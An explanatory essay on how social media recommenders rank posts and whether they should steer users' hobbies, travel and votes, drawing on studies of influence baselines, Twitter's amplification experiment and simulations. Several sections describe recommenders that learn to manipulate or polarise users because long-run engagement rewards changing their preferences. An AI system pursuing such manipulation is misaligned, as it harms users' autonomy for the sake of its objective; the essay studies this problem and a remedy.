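# Should a recommender system steer what people like, where they travel and how they vote?

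## How a feed chooses content, and the question this raises

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the items a user sees from a much larger collection. Video and music services, online shops, news sites and social media platforms all use them. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a typed query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). On a social media platform, the recommender produces the feed, the ordered list of posts that a user scrolls through. Meta, which owns Facebook, personalises a feed for each of more than 2 billion users, and says that most people have more posts waiting than they could browse in one session. The order therefore largely determines which posts people see.

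The simplest order is chronological, with the newest posts from the accounts a user follows shown first. Large platforms mostly rank posts in other ways. On X, formerly Twitter, the ranked "For You" feed opens by default, and users must switch manually to a "Following" feed of posts only from accounts they follow, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. The ranking mainly predicts engagement, meaning user behavior that a platform can count: clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time.

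### From millions of posts to a short list

Platforms keep many details secret, but the general design is well known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blogs, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents, and repeatedly found the same four stages.

In the first stage, moderation, automated filters remove posts that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later stage can rank them lower. This step usually treats all users alike. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest a particular user. On a service built around following, these are largely recent posts from followed accounts. Other services select them with a smaller version of the main prediction model that needs less computing power. In the ranking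 stage, the full model scores each candidate and sorts the list from highest to lowest. Re-ranking then adjusts the order, because high-scoring posts can still make a poor feed if they all concern the same outrageous political story. Instagram, for example, lowers the score of successive posts from one author in its Explore view.

X's recommender system has roughly this structure. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the code that X published in 2025 and found that it gathers about 1,700 candidates per request, from accounts the user follows and others they don't. Filters run both before and after ranking, so the stages overlap more than a diagram suggests. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a model derived from Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, that predicts more than a dozen possible reactions to each post, from a like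 to a report. Another step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and a final filter removes spam and gore.

Candidate generation gets less attention than ranking, but it affects people's chances of developing new interests. Someone who follows only cooks will see a climbing video in their feed only if this stage fetches posts from accounts they don't follow.

### The score

To predict a reaction, the ranking model looks at how similar users responded to similar posts. Similarity can rest on age, location or who follows whom, but past behaviour carries the most weight, as Brown (2026) explains in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity. Brown also quotes a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

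Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if it appears in the feed, and the other reactions are defined the same way. Dwell time is how long the user is likely to look at the post. The three deductions estimate what kind of post it is. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual platform. Brown calls the engagement terms the core ranking algorithm, and the whole sum, including the deductions, the full ranking algorithm.

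In an invented example, two posts compete for one place in a user's feed. One is a video of a beginner getting up an indoor climbing wall, and the other attacks a political party. The formula doesn't specify a unit for dwell time, so the example uses minutes.

| Term | Weight | Climbing: prediction | Climbing: points | Party attack: prediction | Party attack: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
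| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Dwell time (minutes) | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| Total | | | 2.20 | | 1.45 |

The climbing video ranks first, with a score of 2.20 to the attack's 1.45. If the platform decides that its purpose is conversation and raises the weight of a comment from 3 to 10, the video gains 0.14 and reaches 2.34, while the attack gains 1.05 and moves to the top with 2.50. Any comment weight above about 8.8 has this effect. The order also changes if the platform keeps the original weights but drops the deductions, because the engagement terms alone give the attack 2.95 and the video 2.46. In both cases, the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

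Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish between estimating how likely someone is to reply, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, and setting how much a reply counts, which is a judgment by the platform. X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5; the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), an article for people who post professionally, lists more of the August weights: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a quote or a private share, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and still 0.5 for a like. Antipov's article in the Russian technology press, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), also puts a copied link at 40 times a like.

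That ratio is easy to misread because the weights multiply probabilities, not counts of what people did. If a user has an 8% chance of liking a post and a 0.2% chance of copying its link, each term adds 0.04 to the score.

These weights also go out of date quickly because platforms adjust them often. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time, in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, that X had already changed its published file once soon after the 2023 release. One user, Mick, read later code and reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like has a weight of 0.708. This reading is unverified, but it is reason enough not to treat the August values as current.

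Adding up the terms in the formula is a judgment, just as choosing the weights is, because a sum lets plenty of one reaction make up for a lack of another. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation fitted to posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts that link to more and less credible sites, and sometimes widened it. A rule that held posts back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes did narrow it. The result hasn't been tested here on live users, and Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of reflection, though a reply to an attack on a party may just as well be a quarrel.

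Outsiders can check only part of how X's feed works. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depended on models, lists or settings that the release left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release supplied the weights, but X still withheld the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, arguing that publishing them would help spammers, according to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Meta's chief executive has said that the company is also working on merging large language models with its recommenders.

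Such models can have a political tilt that nobody wrote into the code. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues that X's model has learned from past reactions that angry and populist posts draw attention. This is an expert opinion without new measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a platform can push users in a direction that nobody there chose.

### Scoring the next response and scoring a long run

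In machine learning, a policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a feed, the action is showing a post. A reward function is a rule that scores each action. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a reward function to represent how a person in a given state of mind would evaluate the system's actions. The same climbing video may therefore score low for someone who has never climbed and high for that person a year later.

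A platform has no direct access to these evaluations, so it uses engagement as a crude substitute. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whether the user enjoyed the video and would like more, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of dislike, or looked away because a spouse had started talking.

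The formula above scores a post by the likely response to it. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, by trial and error, to earn the highest total reward over many steps. Carroll and colleagues explain that in recommenders trained this way, the reward at each step is generally the engagement at that step.

Suppose a cooking fan's response is worth 2 points for each cooking video and 1.5 for each climbing video. A system that scores only the next response would show cooking every time. But suppose also that after three climbing videos the fan would become interested in climbing, and each further one would be worth 3. Over ten videos, cooking alone would earn 20 points. Climbing alone would earn 4.5 for the first three and 21 for the other seven, a total of 25.5. The climbing total passes the cooking total at the fifth video, so a system trained on the total over ten would favour showing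 climbing from the start. It would do this even if nobody at the platform wanted more climbers, because changing the fan's interests produces the higher total.

The first kind of system can still change people. A cooking fan who sees nothing but cooking for a year may well become a more devoted cook, but the training doesn't reward the system for that change. In practice, the difference between the two kinds is less clear. Thorburn and colleagues report that some platforms let an algorithm choose the weights of the scoring formula to serve one overall measure, such as whether users keep coming back. The weights can therefore reflect a long-run goal even though each score concerns a single post.

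### The question, and three cases

Carroll and colleagues write in an appendix to their paper that any choice of content by a social media system will influence the user. They ask whether the system should actively try to influence people toward or away from certain hobbies, travel interests or political parties, or try to avoid doing so. They raise the question as an example of how hard it would be to write a single objective by hand that produces acceptable behavior in every such situation. Influence here means any difference the system makes to how a person's preferences develop, compared with a stated alternative such as a chronological feed.

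Giving people what they want is an incomplete rule for a feed, because the feed can change what they want. The cooking fan wants recipes today but, after some weeks of climbing videos, may want climbing and be glad of the change. The fan would favor the recipe feed if asked before the videos and might favor the climbing feed if asked afterward, so somebody has to decide which answer should count.

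Telling the system only to do no harm does not get much further, because the feed must still put some post first. Stray and colleagues observe that a rule against false news does not settle which of the remaining stories a news recommender should select, and that anyone who rejects engagement as the goal still has to name another.

Three cases will help test the possible answers. The first is the cooking fan whom a feed could draw into climbing. The hobby would take some money and free time and carry a modest risk of injury, but the fan could quit at any time, and few other people would be affected.

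A traveller planning one holiday is choosing between a crowded, famous city and a lesser-known one, and the feed can show mostly pictures of either. The trip costs more than a climbing session and can't be undone, though the traveller can go elsewhere next time. If the same feed steers many thousands of visitors to one of the cities, residents of both are affected.

The last case is a voter with weak party ties, assuming for now that a feed can change how such a person votes. The voter may change sides again later but cannot withdraw a vote already cast. The vote also affects other people, including those who never opened the app, because everyone lives under the government that the votes produce.

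## What counts as steering, and compared with what

If a cooking fan takes up climbing after weeks of climbing videos in their feed, the cause may be the feed or a friend who had just joined a climbing gym. Saying that the feed influenced the fan means that the fan's interests would probably have developed differently without it. Carroll and colleagues base their definition of influence on this comparison.

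### Influence as a departure from a baseline

They use "cognitive state" to mean a person's state of mind at any moment, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Over ten weeks, the fan passes through a series of these states. Chance plays a part, so the same feed could lead the same fan along many paths, some more likely than others.

Suppose the system does nothing the whole time. The paths the fan might then follow, and their probabilities, make up what Carroll and colleagues call the natural reward evolution. (Each cognitive state has its own reward function, hence the name.) A system influences the fan if it changes any of these probabilities.

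In symbols, θ₀ is the fan's cognitive state in the first week, θ₁ the state in the second, and so on, and ξ = (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ₉) is a whole path. The policy of always doing nothing is π_noop, short for "no operation". Definition 5 in the paper equates the natural reward evolution with the probability distribution P(ξ | π_noop). By Definition 6, a policy π influences the reward if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

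Suppose that without the system, the fan has a 5% chance of becoming keen on climbing within the ten weeks. A feed full of climbing videos that raises the chance to 30% influences the fan. So does a feed of only recipes that lowers it to 1%, even though the fan will almost certainly keep cooking as before and notice nothing. People can also change completely while using a feed that has no influence on them, if they would have been just as likely to change in the same way without it. Because the definition compares whole paths, a feed that only brings the new hobby forward from week eight to week two still has an influence.

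Definition 6 sets no minimum size and gives no direction. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues add a rough test of direction for systems that achieve their objective as well as possible. The objective creates an incentive to influence someone toward a state if that state is the most likely one at the end under every policy that best achieves the objective, but not under inaction. The test is demanding enough that the rise from 5% to 30% would fail it, since staying away from climbing remains the likelier outcome. Yet a much smaller change in many voters' probabilities could decide a close election.

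### Side effects, rewarded changes and intended changes

"Steering" can refer to a side effect, a change that the training objective rewards, or a change that the designers intend. Strictly, only the last two are steering, because a side effect has no aim behind it, but all three can look the same to the user.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) describes how a recommender can change users' tastes as a side effect. Engineers build many recommenders on the assumption that tastes stay fixed. One such design, the contextual bandit, recommends an item, records the response and updates its estimate of what the user likes. In the paper's model, users' tastes move toward whatever they are shown, so the algorithm changes the tastes it is estimating without accounting for the change. Versions that mostly repeat what has worked, and rarely try anything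 else, can make users' preferences diverge. The model assumes that recommendations influence tastes, so we can't use it to learn how strong that influence is in real life.

Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example of a system scored only on how randomly it acts. Its best policy could still change users a great deal compared with inaction. They deliberately count this as an incentive for influence, because successful training brings about the change whether or not the score depends on it.

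The cooking fan from the ten-video example illustrates a rewarded change. Climbing earned 25.5 points and cooking earned 20, but climbing would have earned only 15 if the fan's tastes had stayed fixed. This suggests testing whether a policy would still be worth choosing if preferences didn't change. An intended change needs no such calculation. For example, a platform that wants its users to exercise more could add points to every sports video.

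In the travel case, the famous city might dominate the feed because more people photograph it and more users like the pictures. If the ranking scores only the user's next response, the extra visitors are a side effect. A booking site might instead train its feed on a year of sales. If people who have settled on one city book sooner than undecided people, that training would reward the feed for getting undecided users to settle on a city. Or the platform might deliberately promote the other city to relieve the famous one. Residents would see the same crowds whether they were a side effect or the result of a reward, but the remedy would differ. Somebody has to start measuring a side effect, while a rewarded change will recur until the objective changes.

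A recommender that gives comments a high weight could show voters more attacks on one party and reduce its support, even if the platform's owner only wanted more conversation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, either because more content is available for them or because strong preferences produce more engagement than neutral ones. A system trained on months of engagement might therefore do better by turning a wavering voter into a partisan, possibly for whichever party has more material on the platform. Steering is plainest when an owner adds points to posts from a favourite party.

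An effect can move from one of these categories to another over time. If designers discover that a ranking change helps one party and keep the change because they like that effect, they now intend it. If they dislike the effect but keep the change for the revenue, they still don't intend it, but they can no longer call it an accident.

### What "doing nothing" means for a feed

Definitions 5 and 6 depend on an inaction policy, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to pin down in practice. In their simplest example, a system can either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone, and leaving him alone is clearly inaction. A feed doesn't have that option when someone opens the app, because it has to show some post first. In another of their examples, a feed chooses between clickbait and ordinary news. They treat ordinary news as inaction because a recommender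 based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

One possible baseline is no platform at all. This comparison measures the effect of the whole service, including messages from friends and lost sleep, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. It also doesn't specify what replaces the platform. A voter without the app might watch television news, talk to neighbours or open a rival app, each of which has its own influence. The effect of one person leaving also differs from the effect of everyone leaving, because a traveller who deletes the app can still be influenced by friends whom the app led to visit the famous city.

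A chronological feed keeps the platform and the followed accounts and removes only the ranking. It attracts researchers because platforms can run it easily, but it favours whoever posts most often. It also takes the list of followed accounts as given. Platforms recommend accounts to follow as well as posts (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024, *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*), so the baseline already includes some of the system's earlier influence.

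In a random feed, the system doesn't favor any item, but what people post still affects what users see. If people upload ten times as many pictures of a famous city as of a lesser-known one, the feed will show about ten times as many. On a global platform, much of the feed would also be in languages the user can't read.

The definitions are meant to compare the preferences a person ends up with to those they would have developed anyway. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed an ideal baseline, the preferences people would develop if they had direct access to all content and could take it all in. Because nobody can do that, they used a random feed as a stand-in. They also tried a cruder baseline, the preferences each user started with, so that any later change counted against the system. They reject this as a complete measure because people routinely change on their own, and a system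 trained only to avoid such changes would act to keep their preferences fixed.

The choice of which preferences to score by changed the results in their simulation. A feed trained for long-run engagement scored 7.49 points by the simulated users' current preferences. The same items scored −0.08 by the users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The random feed led to preferences that drifted in the opposite direction from the one in which the trained feed pushed them. The users were artificial, and the researchers built the setting so that the system would gain by changing their preferences, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it on any real platform.

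The choice of baseline can change the direction of the influence as well as its size. In an invented example, a ranked feed shows 1,000 voters with weak party ties 12 posts favourable to party A in every 100. After three months, 520 of them support party A. A chronological feed would have shown them more of these posts, because party A's politicians post many times a day. A random feed would have shown fewer, because most posts are about pets and football. The ranked feed may therefore have raised support for party A relative to a random feed but lowered it relative to a chronological one.

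| Alternative | Posts for party A, per 100 | Supporters after three months | Effect of the ranked feed by this baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20 | 540 | 20 fewer supporters |
| Random feed | 5 | 500 | 20 more |
| No platform | None | 510 | 10 more |
| Preferences at the start | Not applicable | 520 | No difference |

Party A can complain that the ranking holds it back, and party B can complain that the same ranking promotes party A. Each is right relative to its own baseline. Different decisions need different baselines. Someone deciding whether to delete the app needs to compare using it with not using it, and a regulator considering whether to require a chronological option needs to compare the ranking with a chronological feed. A platform choosing between two versions of its ranking can compare them directly, without deciding which baseline is the natural one.

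### How Twitter compared its feed with a chronological one

Research on algorithmic amplification studies how much further a ranking system spreads content than a baseline would. Carroll and colleagues write that the most common baseline is probably the reverse-chronological feed, but that researchers have also used other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform, and still debate which is most appropriate. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news on X, uses the chronological timeline.

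The best-known example comes from Twitter (now X), which kept a random 1% of all users on the old chronological feed when it began to rank its main feed by machine learning in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) compared this control group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users.

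Reach is the number of users who encountered at least one tweet from a given set in a given period. A tweet counted as encountered if at least half of it stayed visible for half a second. Amplification is the percentage by which reach in the ranked group exceeded reach in the chronological group, adjusted for group size. At 0%, users in both groups were equally likely to see something from the set, and at 100%, users with the ranked feed were twice as likely.

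The study covered 3,634 accounts of sitting legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. The ranked feed amplified all the major parties. It amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left in every country except Germany, where the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). Being in government doesn't explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in Britain at the time but were in opposition in Canada. The feed generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

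Real data on the Canadian Liberals illustrate the baseline problem. The ranking helped them compared with a chronological feed, but it helped their main rivals more.

When Huszár and colleagues measured amplification for individual politicians, its link with party disappeared. This can happen because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, if two politicians from one party each reach the same 100 users on the chronological feed, and each reach 150 users on the ranked feed with no overlap, each politician's reach grows by 50%, but their party's grows from 100 users to 300, or 200%. If two politicians from another party make the same individual gains but their audiences never overlap, their party's reach grows from 200 users to 300, or 50%. Whether the ranking favoured the first party therefore depends on whether amplification is measured by politician or by party.

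The results for American news sites also depended on whose political ratings the researchers used. With ratings from AllSides, partisan sites got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got slightly more than the left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, amplification of the partisan left was unusually low, at 10.5%, and most of the other groups differed little.

Even a long-running randomized experiment does not show exactly what would happen without ranking. According to Pappalardo and colleagues, controlled studies of recommenders have a general weakness because the system still affects the control group through other users' choices. On Twitter, people with the chronological feed saw tweets that others had retweeted after finding them in a ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the two groups more alike and that their figures therefore understate the effect.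 Twitter had also used earlier differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study changed in response to the experiment.

The measure also counted a user who saw one Conservative tweet in a day the same as a user who saw fifty. Reach measures what people saw, whereas Definition 6 is about how their preferences developed, so the study doesn't establish influence in that sense. A later experiment on X's feed did look for changes in political views. The researchers also couldn't identify the cause. They suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, which would fit a side effect, but the figures alone can't rule out a rewarded or an intended change.

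### Does a feed always take a side?

People often argue that a feed cannot be neutral, because it must select some content and every selection influences the user.

Carroll and colleagues state the first premise in almost these words, and in their 2022 paper they also claim that any recommender policy will have some influence. Read strictly, that claim conflicts with Definition 6, under which the inaction policy has no influence. They also call settings in which no policy has any influence "uninfluenceable". But the argument still works with the weaker premise that some of the feeds a platform could run would lead users to different preferences than others would. That is an empirical claim, and it could be true of hobbies but false of votes.

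The second premise holds as long as the app is open. A platform that removes all political posts is also making a selection, perhaps one that helps the party voters already know best. Letting users choose their own ranking gives them part of the decision, but someone still sets the default and decides which options to offer.

The argument goes wrong in its conclusion. In ordinary use, "taking a side" means favouring a party, and it doesn't follow that anyone has done that. If the phrase means only that some party ends up with more support than it would have had with a different feed, the conclusion is plausible but not very informative. A printed ballot must list one candidate first, and first place may be worth a few votes, so the officials who set the order can't avoid influencing the election. They can still avoid favouring a candidate by drawing lots.

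The comparison makes platforms look somewhat better than they should. Officials who draw lots don't know in advance whom the order will help, whereas a platform can measure which party its ranking helps and adjust it. Once it has measured this, keeping the ranking is a choice between known outcomes, and the platform can no longer answer the complaint by saying it had to show something. The impossibility argument does at least show that a platform can't escape responsibility by saying it never meant to influence anyone.

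Equal treatment of parties may still be possible, but it can mean several things that conflict. Suppose the chronological feed in the example above, which shows 20 posts per 100 for party A, also shows 10 for party B. A ranking that boosts both by 50% shows 30 and 15, so the gap grows from 10 posts to 15. A ranking that gives each party 15 posts closes the gap, but it cuts party A's share by a quarter and raises party B's by half. A formula that ignores party labels applies the same rule to every post and could produce either result, or neither, depending on how people respond. Equal effects on votes would be even harder to achieve, because the platform would have to know how persuasive each party's posts are, and it might end up showing more posts for the party whose posts are less persuasive.

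## When training for engagement rewards changing the user

In the ten-video example, the feed could score higher by turning a cooking fan into a climbing fan because later clicks counted, the feed could change the fan's preferences, and the fan responded more strongly after the change. When these conditions hold, a feed can come to steer people without anyone intending it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this concern in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, summarise the claim that a recommender can perform well by manipulating users into more predictable preferences instead of catering to the tastes they have. When users are more predictable, the system shows them fewer posts that they will skip. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering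 in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, connect Russell's concern with reinforcement learning, since a system trained that way may come to select posts partly for their long-term effect on the user. Russell later co-wrote both papers by Carroll and colleagues.

### An incentive that comes from the objective

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turn the concern into a definition. Definition 6 was about a single policy, whereas Definition 7 is about the objective. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. In symbols, every optimal policy π* satisfies

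P(ξ | π*) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

Under this definition, there is no incentive to change the person if at least one optimal policy leaves their development as it would have been. Training might still produce another optimal policy that does change them.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Exposure puts Bob in an "influenced" state for the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. He evaluates the system's actions differently in each state:

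| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the objective adds up Bob's evaluations, each made from the state he is in at that step. Engagement works roughly this way, because a click comes from the user as he is at the time. If the system does nothing for H steps, it scores 10H. If it always shows conspiracy content, it scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200.

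| Steps (H) | Doing nothing | Constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Constant influence yields more reward when 90H is greater than 200, which means at horizons of three steps or more. At those horizons, every optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects strongly at the start. One table in the paper lists influence as optimal at every horizon in this example, but that can't be right with these rewards.

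The scores are invented, and a critic could call them rigged, arguing that if the conversion is really so bad for Bob, his natural self should have scored it far below −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the natural Bob may exaggerate his objection until influence no longer gives the higher total, the influenced Bob may exaggerate his enthusiasm until it does again. They also point out that adding the scores assumes that points from the two states are comparable, which philosophers dispute. Training a feed on engagement builds in this assumption without anyone having argued for it, because a click counts the same whether it comes from a sceptic or a convert.

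An actual feed would often lose less at the start than the system loses with Bob. A skipped post adds no engagement, but it does lasting damage only if it drives the user away. Influencing the user could therefore increase total engagement sooner than in the example, if the feed can change the user at all, which is only an assumption in the example.

Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the pattern to simplified settings in which a particular action permanently replaces a person's initial way of evaluating content with another, and chance plays no part. Suppose some policy would average a higher reward per step over an endless run with the changed person than any policy could while leaving the person unchanged. Then, if the horizon is long enough, an objective that adds up the person's current evaluation at each step creates an incentive to influence the person.

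This is because changing someone sets the system back once, but the system gains from the change at every later step. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies. The system starts 200 points behind and then gains 90 per step. "Long enough" has no fixed length in the theorem. If the gain were only 0.1 points per post, making up 200 points would take 2,000 posts, or forty days for someone who sees 50 a day.

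The theorem applies whether or not the change is bad, so it covers a cook who becomes a happy climber as well as Bob. It also suggests that the incentive will be stronger for some interests than for others. A hobby or a party allegiance can produce clicks for years, whereas interest in one holiday destination usually fades after the trip. Suppose a voter reacts to two political posts a day while undecided but would react to five as a partisan. This kind of training would reward making that voter a partisan more than it would reward changing which of two cities a traveller prefers.

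### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

If influencing users raises engagement only over many steps, training the system on the next response alone might remove the incentive, but it can also backfire. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations. A system trained only on the next response isn't penalized for that distrust.

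In an invented version, a trusting user's response is worth 3 points for clickbait and 2 for ordinary news. One clickbait item leaves the user so disillusioned that every later item is worth only 1. Over a single step, clickbait wins by 3 to 2. Over ten steps, constant clickbait earns 12 points and constant news earns 20, so here the longer horizon removes the bad incentive. (The highest total, 21, comes from showing news nine times and clickbait last, because the lost trust then falls outside the horizon. The best policy in the paper's own version has the same quirk. A feed that plans several steps ahead before every post never reaches that last step.)

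According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and tested the idea successfully. Their source is a 2019 talk about YouTube's system.

A longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence possible, since a system can't learn a five-step strategy while training on three steps. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical feed whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which also lets the system learn how to form addictive habits in users.

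Lengthening the planning horizon can create an incentive to influence people and then remove it. In one of their constructed cases, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, after which the changed person's response earns 9 points, then one point less at each later step. In total, influence earns more than doing nothing only when the horizon is six to fifteen steps. A designer who extended the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create the incentive, and extending it to twenty would remove it. In practice, each kind of influence would have its own thresholds, and nobody would know them in advance.

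### What simulated recommenders learned to do

A system may not act on every incentive its objective creates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behavior would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the training method would lead the system to learn that behavior, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. For example, a recommender's incentive to drive away unpredictable users may be present but not revealed, because its training never connects today's recommendations with who uses it tomorrow.

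Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests to find out what reveals a hidden incentive. In one, a system must predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate guess for each is zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which makes it easier to predict. Systems with ordinary training passed the test by guessing zero. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, a method that runs several systems side by side, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the copies' settings.

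The scoring rule was the same in both cases. The added selection step made the difference, because it favours systems whose earlier actions have made their present task easier. In a simulated news recommender, where users were programmed to become more interested in whatever they saw, users' interests changed earlier, faster and more under population-based training. The mix of people using the service also changed more for the same level of performance.

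This matters for ordinary platforms, even those that score only the next response. A company that tests several rankings for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks in the final week adds its own selection step. If one ranking got the most clicks because it had made its users more predictable over the previous three weeks, the company would keep it without knowing why it did best.

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied reinforcement learning directly. They point out that a recommender records clicks but not the opinions behind them. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but the first student is more likely to read an article about federal politics. The researchers therefore add users' hidden opinions to their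 causal diagram. Recommendations can change these opinions, and the opinions affect later clicks. A system can exploit this link without representing opinions, because it only has to learn which early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a small political news service run by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The system consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views. They based their model of the users on a known cause of opinion change on social media, but the simulation was far smaller than any real platform.

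In most earlier simulations, researchers wrote the rules of preference change by hand and then ran a recommender on the simulated users. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues also needed hand-written rules for their artificial users, but they tested whether a platform could learn such rules from its own logs. They collected 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a model that estimates a user's next preferences from earlier choices, without access to the preferences themselves. The researchers checked the model against users whose true preferences they knew, and it predicted how preferences would develop almost as well as a calculation that had access to the true rules. It could also predict roughly how a group of users would change with a random feed.

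In this setting, users with certain preferences chose less randomly and so produced more engagement. Reinforcement learning pushed users toward one such set of preferences. Training on the next response alone pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

All three studies built the possibility of influence into their simulations, as Krueger and colleagues say outright about theirs. The studies establish that common training methods can find and use such an opportunity when it exists, even when nobody programs them to look for it. They can't show how often the opportunity exists for real users.

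### Penalising shifts away from a baseline

If a model can predict how a feed will change its users, a platform can use the predictions before releasing the feed. In a remedy that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022, the platform trains a model of users on its logs and lets a candidate recommender interact with simulated users. It gives each item that a simulated user chooses three scores, based on the user's current preferences, the preferences the user started with, and the preferences the user would have had with a random feed. It then trains the recommender to maximise the sum of the three scores instead of the first alone. An item that appeals only to the changed user gets a high first score but low scores on the other two.

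| Simulated feed | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences with a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Trained on the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Trained on the long run with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The totals come from the paper and differ slightly from the sums of the rounded scores. The penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

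These figures come from training on the artificial users themselves. When the researchers trained the penalised feed on the learned model instead, as a real platform would have to do, it still scored 15.52 in total. The model was less reliable for evaluating the unpenalised feed, with an estimated total of 7.17 for the version trained on the model, when the true figure was 3.36. The penalised feed still ranked higher, but a company relying on the model's estimates would have underestimated the harm in the unpenalised feed.

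Suppose such a penalty is applied to the cooking fan, whose tastes would have stayed the same with a random feed. Ten cooking videos then score 20 points on each of the three measures, or 60 in total. Ten climbing videos score 25.5 by the fan's current preferences but only 15 on each of the other two measures, or 55.5 in total. The penalised system therefore keeps recommending cooking, even if the fan would have been delighted to take up climbing.

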